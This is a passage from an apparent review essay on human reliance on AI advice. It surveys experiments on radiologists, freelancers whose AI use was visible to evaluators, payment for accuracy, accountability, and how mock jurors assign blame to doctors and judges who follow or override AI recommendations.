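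Automation neglect can't explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists' assessments worse, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still improves. The second error is treating the AI's estimate as independent of one's own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, and for a particular image a radiologist puts the chance at 60% and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the abnormality because it is three times the usual rate. If the radiologist treats it as a separate clue, she will become more convinced, and the estimated rule takes her from 60% to 67%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same image and is lower than hers, which is often a reason to become less convinced, so it can mislead her even though she gives it too little weight.

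When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists reported higher probabilities with its help than without it, whereas a perfect reasoner would have reported lower ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also found no support for an explanation based on liability, in which radiologists raise their estimates when the AI's estimate is higher than theirs but refuse to lower them when it is lower, for fear of ruling out a real disease. When the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates on average, and their accuracy improved. This result counts against only this one effect of liability, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers in the experiment, so liability may still affect radiologists' daily work.

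### Trust and behaviour in the same experiment

Most of these experiments show that people give advice too little weight, but not that they trusted it. Yaniv measured only the estimates and the students' uncertainty about them. When Logg and colleagues varied the label, they recorded participants' confidence in their own estimates but not their trust in the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the weight radiologists gave the AI from their answers. Of the 104 radiologists who commented on the tool, 57 called it helpful, which suggests goodwill but does not measure trust. Mishra and colleagues asked about trust after the task, but the override rate of 30.5% includes both trusting and distrustful participants.

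Experiments that measured both attitude and behaviour had mixed results. Beck and his co-authors used people's knowledge of the error counts in place of a trust questionnaire, and many people acted against what they knew. In the airline experiment, people's average confidence favoured the algorithm more strongly than their choices did. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who were more confident in the AI asked for its advice more and copied more of it, so attitude and behaviour mostly matched. Self-confidence mattered at least as much as confidence in the AI, as Lee and Moray's model predicts.

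There is also evidence that people can rely on advice too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that when nothing was at stake, people with access to AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Some must have given up answers that they knew, or could have worked out, for wrong suggestions from the AI. People therefore do not always show egocentric discounting when they receive advice. One difference is that Yaniv's students had already committed to an estimate, whereas someone who would otherwise say "I don't know" has no answer to defend.

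### Remedies for particular biases

If discounting depends on having an opinion to defend, one remedy is to show people the advice before they form an opinion. *Context of advice* notes that people combine several estimates well when their own is not among them. The risk is that people without a view of their own may accept whatever the system suggests. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, however, the participants who had to answer first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions.

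Feedback on accuracy addresses people's appraisal errors, including errors about their own ability. He and colleagues tested a tutorial that helped people judge their own performance. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but the tutorial may have made reliance worse among those who had underrated themselves. Agarwal and colleagues mention a 2026 analysis by Martin that also links accurate self-assessment to better use of AI, though only as a correlation. Radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from AI assistance.

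Explanations have been less successful at helping people judge when the AI is right. In the used-car experiment, they raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not measurably help people reject wrong advice. The net effect was good because the AI was usually right, but explanations that mainly make advice more persuasive would do harm if the system were poor. He and colleagues found that their explanations improved neither people's view of their own ability nor their reliance on the AI.

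The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to give people some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. If the manager may change the AI's forecast by at most five orders, she can add at most five to its error. That is a small loss of accuracy if she would otherwise ignore a forecast that is typically twice as accurate as hers. Giving her this limited control might also reduce intent errors that come from wanting to feel in charge, but it wouldn't change her beliefs about accuracy.

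None of this teaches people to allow for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, and failing to do so may be the hardest error to correct. To avoid the problem, Agarwal and colleagues propose that the AI decide the cases in which its estimate is clear enough, and that radiologists decide most of the others without seeing its estimate. The researchers calculate that radiologists should use AI assistance in only a minority of cases, given the errors they now make, but in many more if they learned to combine the AI's estimate with their own evidence correctly.

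## Experiments that make decision makers accountable

Researchers have varied accountability mainly by letting an evaluator see how much decision makers relied on the AI, by telling them they would have to justify their decisions, or by paying them for accuracy. Workers relied less on an AI when an evaluator could see how often they followed it. Paying for accuracy has mostly led people to use advice better, although some older experiments found the opposite. Having to justify a decision made people rely more on the AI in some studies and less in others.

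### When an evaluator can see the reliance

The clearest evidence comes from a field experiment. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories such as dog, clock and truck. All had done similar work on the platform. The job paid $10 for about half an hour. Workers knew that the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay, and that a human resources (HR) specialist's assessments would guide the choice.

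Each worker sorted 50 images into categories. After choosing a category, she saw the recommendation of an AI system, which she knew was right 85% of the time. If it differed from her answer, she could keep her own or switch to the AI's. Almog randomly divided the workers into groups. For about a third of them, the HR specialist would see only the percentage of their final answers that were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate if they did the same task again with the AI's help.

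Both groups were therefore accountable for their accuracy, and neither had to justify anything. The only difference was whether the specialist could see their reliance. One worker later withdrew, which left 449:

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switch rate (share of disagreements) | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Switches as a share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
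| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% accuracy | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance was visible switched answers about two fewer times in 50 images and got one or two more images wrong. The difference in first answers was too small to be statistically significant.

Almog concludes from the figures in the last row that visibility destroys one in four potentially successful collaborations. A collaboration is successful if the worker and the AI together do better than the AI would alone. About 25 in every 100 workers managed this when their reliance was hidden, and about 6 fewer did when it was visible. This drop is about a quarter of the successful workers but only about 6% of all workers.

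The workers whose reliance was visible did not make up for their lower switch rate. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. To test whether they had become better at choosing which recommendations to reject, Almog took the workers whose reliance was hidden and simulated cancelling 14% of their switches at random, which brought their reliance down to the first group's level. Their average gain from the AI's help fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, close to the first group's gain of 20.3 points. The extra recommendations that the first group rejected were therefore about as good as a random selection.

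Visibility accounts for only part of the under-reliance in this experiment. Always copying the AI would have given 85% accuracy. Workers whose reliance was hidden scored 5.9 points below that, and those whose reliance was visible scored a further 2.7 points lower. About two-thirds of the visible group's shortfall was therefore present even when nobody could see who had followed the AI. Overconfidence, egocentric discounting or a wish to decide for oneself could explain that part.

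### The fear of seeming unsure

Workers might worry that using AI heavily makes them look lazy, unskilled or unsure of themselves. To find out which, Almog told workers after the last image that the firm would leave public feedback on their Upwork profiles, where future employers could read it. Each worker could choose one closing statement for the feedback: that she worked hard, was highly skilled, or had confidence in her own judgement.

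The workers whose reliance had been visible also read that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. They were told that heavy use might worry future employers and that the statement they chose could help address this. In this group, 25.8% chose the statement about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the others. The statement about effort was the most popular in both groups, chosen by 48.7% of these workers and 57.3% of the others.

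In a later questionnaire, 284 workers rated how important it was to signal each quality to employers. Confidence in one's own judgement came last for work in general and first for work with AI.

Almog's message suggested to workers that heavy AI use might look bad, so we cannot tell from their choices how many would have worried about this without the message. But it did not say which quality employers would doubt, and the workers moved mainly towards confidence in their judgement. When given the chance, about 30% of them also asked Almog to leave their AI use out of the feedback, and Almog then left it out for everyone.

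A worker with this fear can believe that the AI is right 85% of the time and still keep an answer she thinks is probably wrong. Judged by accuracy, that is an intent error. Almog did not measure trust or ask workers how sure they were of each answer, so we can't tell from the experiment how many overrides were of this kind. But people who had the same information about the AI did rely on it less when someone was watching.

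Almog also tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible, in case they feared that a stranger would read too much into their use of AI. These workers learned that the HR specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform. The reassurance made no difference. Switches fell by 4.6 percentage points of all images with it and by 4.0 points without it. Some workers said that it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they then tried to meet by using the AI less.

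The experiment may still overstate the effect of visibility, because telling workers that a specialist will see how often they change their answers suggests that the employer considers this important, whatever the instructions say about accuracy. Staff may think about it less in a hospital where software has always logged these changes. Almog argues that the effect is more likely to be larger in ordinary workplaces, because managers there seldom judge only accuracy on a single task. In Almog's companion study with online volunteers, people followed the AI less when others could see whether they did, even though the observers' opinions didn't affect their pay and following the AI less reduced their chance of a bonus.

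### Money and pressure to perform

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that accepting an AI's answer takes no effort, whereas working out one's own does. Paying people for accuracy should therefore make them think harder, but this will improve their decisions only if they can improve on the AI's answer.

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, report that two older experiments found that financial incentives could undermine the benefits of an algorithm, apparently because people put in unproductive effort instead of relying on it. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) studied when people use a decision rule in a task that partly depends on chance. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, studied accounting decisions and described the effects of incentives, feedback and justification as "paradoxical".

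Suppose a rule is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and no available information can identify the exceptions. Someone with nothing at stake may follow the rule and get 70% right, while someone paid for each correct answer may try to spot the exceptions. If she overrides the rule in 30% of cases, she will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

A much larger experiment, reported in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), found the opposite effect on reliance. Greiner and colleagues asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the nightly prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Payment for accuracy and the tournament both made people rely more on an algorithm's advice. When the advice came from an ordinary AI algorithm, payment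 for accuracy raised the weight people gave it by 0.14 for the first apartment and by about 0.09 for later ones.

Relying more on the algorithm was sensible here, because a statistical prediction of the true prices gave its estimates about 16 times as much weight as the participants' own. But paying participants for accuracy did not reliably improve their final estimates, because they still differed widely in how good their first estimates were and how much weight they gave the algorithm's advice.

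The participants who were paid more for accuracy also spent about six seconds longer on their own first estimates. With the ordinary AI algorithm, those estimates did not become measurably better, so the extra effort was largely unproductive, much as in the older experiments. Yet these participants gave the algorithm more weight, which suggests that working harder on their own answers doesn't necessarily make people less willing to take advice.

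The amount of pressure may also matter. *Decision aid reliance* (2011) reports an experiment in which 403 students used a decision aid that was right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, under one to four kinds of pressure to perform. As pressure grew, reliance tended to rise to a peak, and further pressure could then reduce it. This pattern was weaker for the aid that was right 90% of the time. It could help explain why experiments with modest bonuses disagree with those that used heavier pressure. However, each of the 20 combinations of pressure and reliability had only about 20 students, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

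### Two experiments in which money improved the use of advice

Money can also make people more discriminating about advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI was right about most reviews, but the researchers chose a set in which it was wrong about half. Of the 85 people in the analysis, some expected a fixed payment. The others could lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on a high-stakes review, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake on a low-stakes one.

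With high stakes, people who had started with a wrong answer were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch when the AI was right. Compared with people on fixed pay, they were no better at resisting wrong advice, and people with low stakes were worse at it. Overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with bonuses, so the better use of good advice did not produce better results.

In a second experiment, with 76 people, Haduong and Smith added explanations that highlighted words in the reviews. High stakes no longer gave a statistically significant advantage in accepting correct advice. People were again worse at resisting wrong advice with low stakes than with fixed pay. The samples were small and the AI performed unusually poorly on these reviews, so the results are weak evidence about how people use a good system.

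A larger set of experiments tested advice that was almost always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In some groups, each correct answer earned 10 cents, each wrong answer cost 10 cents, and saying "I don't know" cost nothing.

The money made people ask for the AI's advice less often. In one experiment, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. In another, they asked on 4.5 instead of 5.3, and accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people could not avoid it, the money raised accuracy from 7% to 14%.

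In the last two of these experiments, people without the AI were about 27% accurate whether or not money was at stake. The gain among people with the AI therefore probably came from overriding it more, rather than from remembering the films better. Even with money at stake, people with the AI did worse than people without it.

These results don't show that higher stakes drive people away from good advice. In Haduong and Smith's first experiment, higher stakes led people to accept more correct advice. The film experiments offered hardly any correct advice to reject, so someone who became suspicious of every AI answer would have improved her score just as much as someone who could tell good answers from bad.

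### Having to justify a decision

Researchers who study automation have mostly seen accountability as a cure for over-reliance. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an example of the problem. Students flew simulated flights, some with an automatic aid that announced events and recommended actions. On six occasions, the aid recommended something that the other instruments showed to be wrong. The students knew that those instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, but they followed the aid in 3.92 of the six cases on average. They did so even though they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%.

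Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, proposed accountability to other people as a remedy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in an experiment that people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less uncritically on automation and were less likely to follow its recommendations when other evidence contradicted them. This does not mean that accountability made them favour their own opinion, since a person at the simulator can check a gauge that is never wrong. The radiographer with the wrist X-ray has no such gauge, so accountability might only make her look at the same image again.

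Accountability does not always have this effect. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in airline-style flying. Perhaps pilots already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter can add little. Reminding people of their responsibility may also be too weak a treatment. In a hiring study described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision did not help.

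The need to justify a decision sometimes makes people rely more on an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, wanted to know how managers use advice when they have to report a figure to outsiders. They recruited 410 members of the public online and asked them to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others would state the value on a business loan application, a reporting decision that a lender would examine.

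Each participant made a first estimate, then received a second one from either an algorithm or an estate agent. Some also learned that the adviser was accurate 90% of the time. These were the average weights that people gave the algorithm's advice:

| | No accuracy rate shown | 90% accuracy rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Reporting to a lender | 0.72 | 0.70 |

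When people weren't given an accuracy rate, they relied more on the algorithm if they had to report the value. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people consider algorithms objective and expect a lender to care about objectivity. In a further experiment, people preferred algorithms over human advisers more strongly when their goal was to be objective than when it was to be accurate.

People who were deciding whether to sell relied more on the algorithm when they saw its accuracy rate, but people who were reporting did not. Showing the same rate for an estate agent did raise the weight that people who were reporting gave to the agent's advice, from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted that accountable people would examine the rate more critically and notice that it meant the algorithm was sometimes wrong. A simpler possibility is that people who were reporting already relied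 heavily on the algorithm, which left less room for an increase.

The comparison has another problem, which is that the second estimate was always 6% below the participant's own. A seller may not want to hear that her house is worth less, whereas a borrower may prefer a cautious figure on a legal document. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the estate agent's estimate was also lower, and people gave it about the same weight in both situations when they saw no accuracy rate. Still, the two decisions differed in more than accountability, and the difference in felt pressure was modest. People reporting a figure rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for those deciding whether to sell.

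Studies of accountants and auditors have found a different result. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that in earlier research on financial reporting, people generally gave less weight to algorithms than to human advisers, especially when the risk of inspection was high. An auditor who expects an inspector to ask how she reached a figure may find it easier to describe a colleague's reasoning than a model's. Lerner and Tetlock's theory is consistent with both results, since it predicts that people who know what an audience wants will tend to provide it.

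### Accountability and selective acceptance

Accountability could also change which advice people accept without changing how much they accept overall. In an earlier survey experiment in the Netherlands, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat found that people were more inclined to adopt algorithmic advice when it matched their stereotypes. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes their plan to repeat the experiment with one change. Before deciding, some participants, chosen at random, would learn that they were accountable. The abstract describes the design but reports no results.

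An average switch rate could easily hide an effect of this kind. A caseworker might accept 80% of the advice that fits her stereotypes and 40% of the advice that does not. If she receives equal amounts of both, she accepts 60% overall. If accountability led her to accept 60% of each, her overall rate would stay the same, but she would treat people more fairly. To detect the change, researchers have to record what the advice was about as well as how often people followed it.

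Accepting advice more fairly does not always make decisions more accurate. If advice that fits the stereotype is right more often, accepting it and advice that contradicts the stereotype equally often could increase errors. Researchers would need to compare the decisions with correct answers before concluding that accountability had improved them.

### What unequal blame explains

In the blame calculation, the radiographer expects extra blame only for her errors. The workers in Almog's experiment risked a penalty for every switch, even a correct one, because the HR specialist would see how many times they had switched.

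Almog's model of their choice is simple. Suppose κ is the AI's accuracy and λ is the penalty a worker expects for each switch, as a fraction of the credit she expects for each correct answer. She should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below:

κ − λ

If she expects no penalty for switching to the AI's answer, she should keep her own only when she is more than 85% sure of it. If she expects to lose a fifth of the credit for a correct answer each time she switches, the threshold falls to 65%. Her accuracy then falls because she will keep some answers that are less likely to be right than the AI's. If she expects a reward for using AI, λ is negative and the threshold rises above 85%. Her accuracy falls in this case too, because she will give up some answers that are more likely to be right than the AI's.

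When some of the workers later scored other people's profiles, they took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI reliance and added one point for each percentage point of accuracy. A worker who expected the HR specialist to be equally strict would keep any answer she was more than 49% sure of (0.85 − 0.36). The actual fall in switching was fairly small, perhaps because workers expected a milder penalty or were seldom between 49% and 85% sure.

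The same idea changes the radiographer's calculation. Without any blame, her total loss over the 26 disagreements is 80 if she follows the AI and 180 if she overrides it. If she is blamed only for errors she makes by following the AI, the blame has to reach 12.5 per error to close that gap. If people think a little less of her each time she follows the AI, whether or not it is right, a penalty of 4 is enough because it applies 26 times (80 + 26 × 4 = 184). Mild disapproval of frequent AI use may therefore reduce reliance as much as heavy blame for particular mistakes.

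Unequal blame also helps to explain why paying people for accuracy usually has a different effect from watching them. Payment for accuracy works like equal blame for both kinds of error, so people have less reason to override a more accurate AI. The results of Greiner and colleagues fit this prediction, as does the increase in correct switches in Haduong and Smith's first experiment. The older experiments on incentives do not, perhaps because participants thought that extra effort would let them beat the rule, which would be an appraisal error.

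The model is less informative about justification. It can explain why the borrowers relied more on an algorithm if we assume that a lender would blame them more for departing from an objective estimate. It can also explain why auditors rely less on algorithms if we assume that inspectors would blame them more for following one. Both assumptions are plausible, so the model can be made to fit either result afterwards, but it predicts neither. A proper test would ask people beforehand how much blame they expected for an error made by following the algorithm and for one made by ignoring it. Aghazadeh and colleagues asked participants how concerned they were about justifying their use of the advice, but this does not show which error they expected to be blamed for more.

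People who are responsible for a decision may also turn to AI to share that responsibility or pass it on. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) notes that people may underuse AI that would help them, but may also delegate responsibility strategically. Someone who follows a system for this reason might have little trust in it.

### A trial that varies trust and accountability separately

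None of these experiments varied both people's trust in an AI and their accountability for the result. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), a trial registered in March 2026, is designed to vary both. The registry lists it as running until December 2027, and no results have appeared yet.

Participants will forecast product demand from two numerical features, and most of them will then receive an AI tool's forecast. The researchers will vary trust by giving participants different information about how the tool was developed, what data it learned from and how reliable it is. They will vary accountability by making either the participant or an outside analytics team responsible for the tool's errors. Combining these conditions gives four groups, and a fifth group will work without the AI. Each group will have about 80 people, or about 400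 in total. The main measure will be weight on advice, and the researchers will also record forecast accuracy.

The most informative comparison will be among people who have good reason to trust the tool. If those who are responsible for its errors give it less weight than those who are not, accountability can make people rely less on a tool even when they trust it. The blame calculation predicts this result, because people risk less blame for following the tool when another team is responsible for its errors. If the two groups give it the same weight, fear of blame probably matters little in this kind of task.

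A difference could also have another explanation. The analytics team is supposed to monitor and correct the AI, so participants may think the tool is more accurate when the team is responsible, and rely on it more for that reason. The accountability treatment would then have changed their trust as well. Asking participants how accurate they think the tool is would help separate the two effects.

A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will divide accountability into three parts: liability (who bears the blame for an error), auditability (whether anyone monitors performance), and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI's output). Auditability is the closest to what Almog varied, although monitoring performance differs from monitoring reliance. Contestability may work more like the limited control that makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm.

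The first experiment is large enough to detect a fairly small overall effect of accountability, but not a small difference in that effect between people who trust the tool and people who do not. If the weight on advice has a standard deviation of about 0.3 across participants, comparing the two groups who are responsible for errors with the two who are not gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.09. For the same chance of detecting that accountability matters more when trust is high, its effect would have to differ by about 0.19 between the high-trust and low-trust groups. That is twice the effect that payment for accuracy had on later estimates in Greiner and colleagues' much larger experiment.

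## Who gets blamed: experiments with mock jurors and the public

Fear of blame gives a doctor a reason to override an accurate AI only if she expects more blame for following it than for ignoring it. In interviews, doctors have said they fear being blamed for either. To find out whom people blame, researchers ask members of the public to judge invented cases in which someone received advice from a computer and things went badly. In most of these experiments, participants judged people who had rejected the advice more harshly than those who had followed it.

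### A harmful dose of a cancer drug

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) turned the cancer example from Price and colleagues' legal argument into an experiment. In March 2020, they recruited about 2,000 US adults and told each of them about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard dose (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less liability. The researchers excluded about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356 participants.

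Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023 and extended it to Germany. German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The German participants were 248 physicians from four academic hospitals, who took the role of the court's expert, and 1,358 members of the public. These are the average ratings from both experiments:

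| Participants | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI recommended the other | Nonstandard dose, AI recommended it | Nonstandard dose, AI recommended the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 sample, the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Participants therefore cared about both, but the AI's recommendation counted for nearly twice as much.

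A doctor can follow both the AI and standard care when the AI recommends the standard dose, but has to go against one of them when it recommends a nonstandard dose. Price and colleagues' argument implies that following standard care is then safer for her. But participants in the 2020 study rated the doctor who rejected the AI's nonstandard advice lower (4.55) than the one who accepted it (5.09), even though the patient who received the nonstandard dose was harmed.

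The pattern was weaker in the later samples. Among US adults in 2023, the AI's backing added only 0.42 points, but the two US samples were recruited separately, so it is hard to tell whether attitudes had changed. None of the three new groups clearly preferred accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice, and Tacconelli and colleagues call the two choices statistically equivalent. However, their test counts any difference smaller than half a standard deviation (roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points on this scale) as equivalent, so the 0.54-point gap in the 2020 sample would also have qualified.

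The German physicians were more lenient than either public. They rated accepting the AI's nonstandard advice as highly as accepting its standard advice, and gave their lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both the AI and standard care. The German public gave somewhat more weight to standard care than to the AI. In both countries, overriding the AI gave the doctor in this case no clear protection.

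### A brain bleed that only the AI found

The radiographer with the wrist X-ray would face a simpler accusation if the wrist turned out to be broken, because the patient's lawyer could point out that the AI had found the fracture and she had not. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues about radiologists in this position. Of the 1,334 participants, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. Each decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

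Some participants also learned one of the AI's error rates. They read either that 1% of its "normal" results were wrong or that 50% of its "abnormal" results were wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on a radiology news site, gives the share of each group that sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
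|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist was clearly worse off when the AI had found the bleed, but got little protection when the AI had missed the bleed too, since the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% was not statistically significant.

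Bernstein argues that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes errors. This fits the result for the 50% error rate, but the 1% rate also helped the radiologist, even though it makes the AI look very reliable. Participants may have reasoned that if such a good system also missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. In that case, they were using the error rates as evidence about the radiologist, as jurors should.

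The 50% rate may have helped the radiologist more than it should have. Suppose 5% of scans show a bleed, and an AI correctly classifies 95% of the scans with a bleed and 95% of those without. In 1,000 scans, it will flag about 48 of the 50 bleeds and about 48 of the 950 normal scans. About half of its alarms will be false, even though it is a good system and each alarm deserves a careful look. A juror who hears only the 50% figure could easily conclude that the radiologist was right to ignore the AI.

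Bernstein, Baird and colleagues then tested whether radiologists could reduce their malpractice risk by changing how they work with AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026, describes a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

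Among participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% (106 of 142) sided with the patient. Among those who read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without the AI and then with it, only 52.9% (74 of 140) did. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the share who sided with the patient when there was no AI.

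The radiologist received the same warning from the AI and reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so participants were judging the process as well as the outcome. It is less clear what they liked about the process, because the radiologist in the second version both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. A third group, reading about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result, would help separate the two.

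The process that participants preferred may also have a drawback. If Lerner and Tetlock are right about people who commit to an answer early, reading the scan first could protect radiologists from blame for overriding the AI but also make them more likely to override it when they shouldn't.

### Giving up one's own opinion

When the AI in Bernstein's experiment missed the bleed, the radiologist had missed it too. The accountability explanation depends more on cases where a doctor has the right answer but gives it up because the computer disagrees. People might find this especially hard to forgive.

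In *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to read about a doctor whose decision had turned out badly. The doctor had agreed with an older kind of computerised decision aid, followed it against his own opinion, overridden it, or worked without one. Participants found less fault with the doctor who had agreed with the aid, or followed it against his own opinion, than with the one who had no aid. They found about as much fault with the doctor who had overridden the aid as with the one who had none.

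A more realistic experiment produced less consistent results. For *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent a DVD of a mock trial to 1,000 US adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The case concerned a patient with possible appendicitis. In some versions, the doctor had used the Alvarado score, which estimates from a patient's symptoms how likely appendicitis is. In the 2006 paper, an early conference report, jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who had ignored a high score. The same researchers' published paper, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), reports that using the aid had no influence on the verdict. In both accounts, jurors who found against the doctor wanted a harsher punishment if he had defied the aid.

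A doctor who overrides an accurate AI will make more errors, as well as risking harsher judgement for them. In the radiographer's 26 disagreements with the AI, always following it leads to 8 errors and always overriding it leads to 18. Suppose every error ended in a trial, and she lost 50% of the trials after following the AI and 73% after overriding it, as in the brain-bleed case. She would lose 4 trials by following it and about 13 by overriding it. If she lost 50% either way, the figures would be 4 and 9, so the extra errors account for more than half of the difference. Tobia and colleagues likewise point out that liability depends on both how likely harm is and how people judge the doctor afterwards.

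This calculation treats all errors alike, but a missed fracture is much more likely to end in court than an unnecessary scan. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result. Fear of liability may therefore make a radiologist follow the AI's alarms, including false ones. It gives her less reason to accept the AI's finding that nothing is wrong when she has seen something suspicious herself.

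### A judge who follows an algorithm

Following advice does not protect everyone from blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) described a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another accident and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed or rejected a recommendation from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a 10-point scale.

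In Ozer and colleagues' first study, which combined US samples of 923 and 1,842 people, participants blamed a judge more for following an algorithm's advice (by 9% of the scale) or overriding it (by 6%) than for deciding alone. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and advice from a probation officer had similar effects. Participants also blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. These results did not clearly support either of legal scholars' predictions, that judges could escape blame by following an algorithm and that they would attract more by ignoring it.

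In a second study, with 1,423 people, both increases were smaller and no longer statistically significant. On the most cautious reading of the two studies, the algorithm's advice made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

The second study also suggests why agreeing with the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Participants who thought the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement assigned more blame. One explained that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues caution that this part of their analysis is fragile, because people who hold that view may differ from others in ways that also affect how much they blame. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least.

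In the blame calculation, someone who is blamed equally for both kinds of error does best to follow the more accurate adviser. A judge faces more lopsided blame, because the public rarely learns that someone in prison would have stayed sober on probation. If people blame judges only for releasing dangerous defendants, a judge who fears blame has a reason to follow an algorithm that recommends prison and to override one that recommends probation. Ozer and colleagues' experiment cannot show how strong this pressure is, because the judge granted probation in every version.

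### When blame costs money

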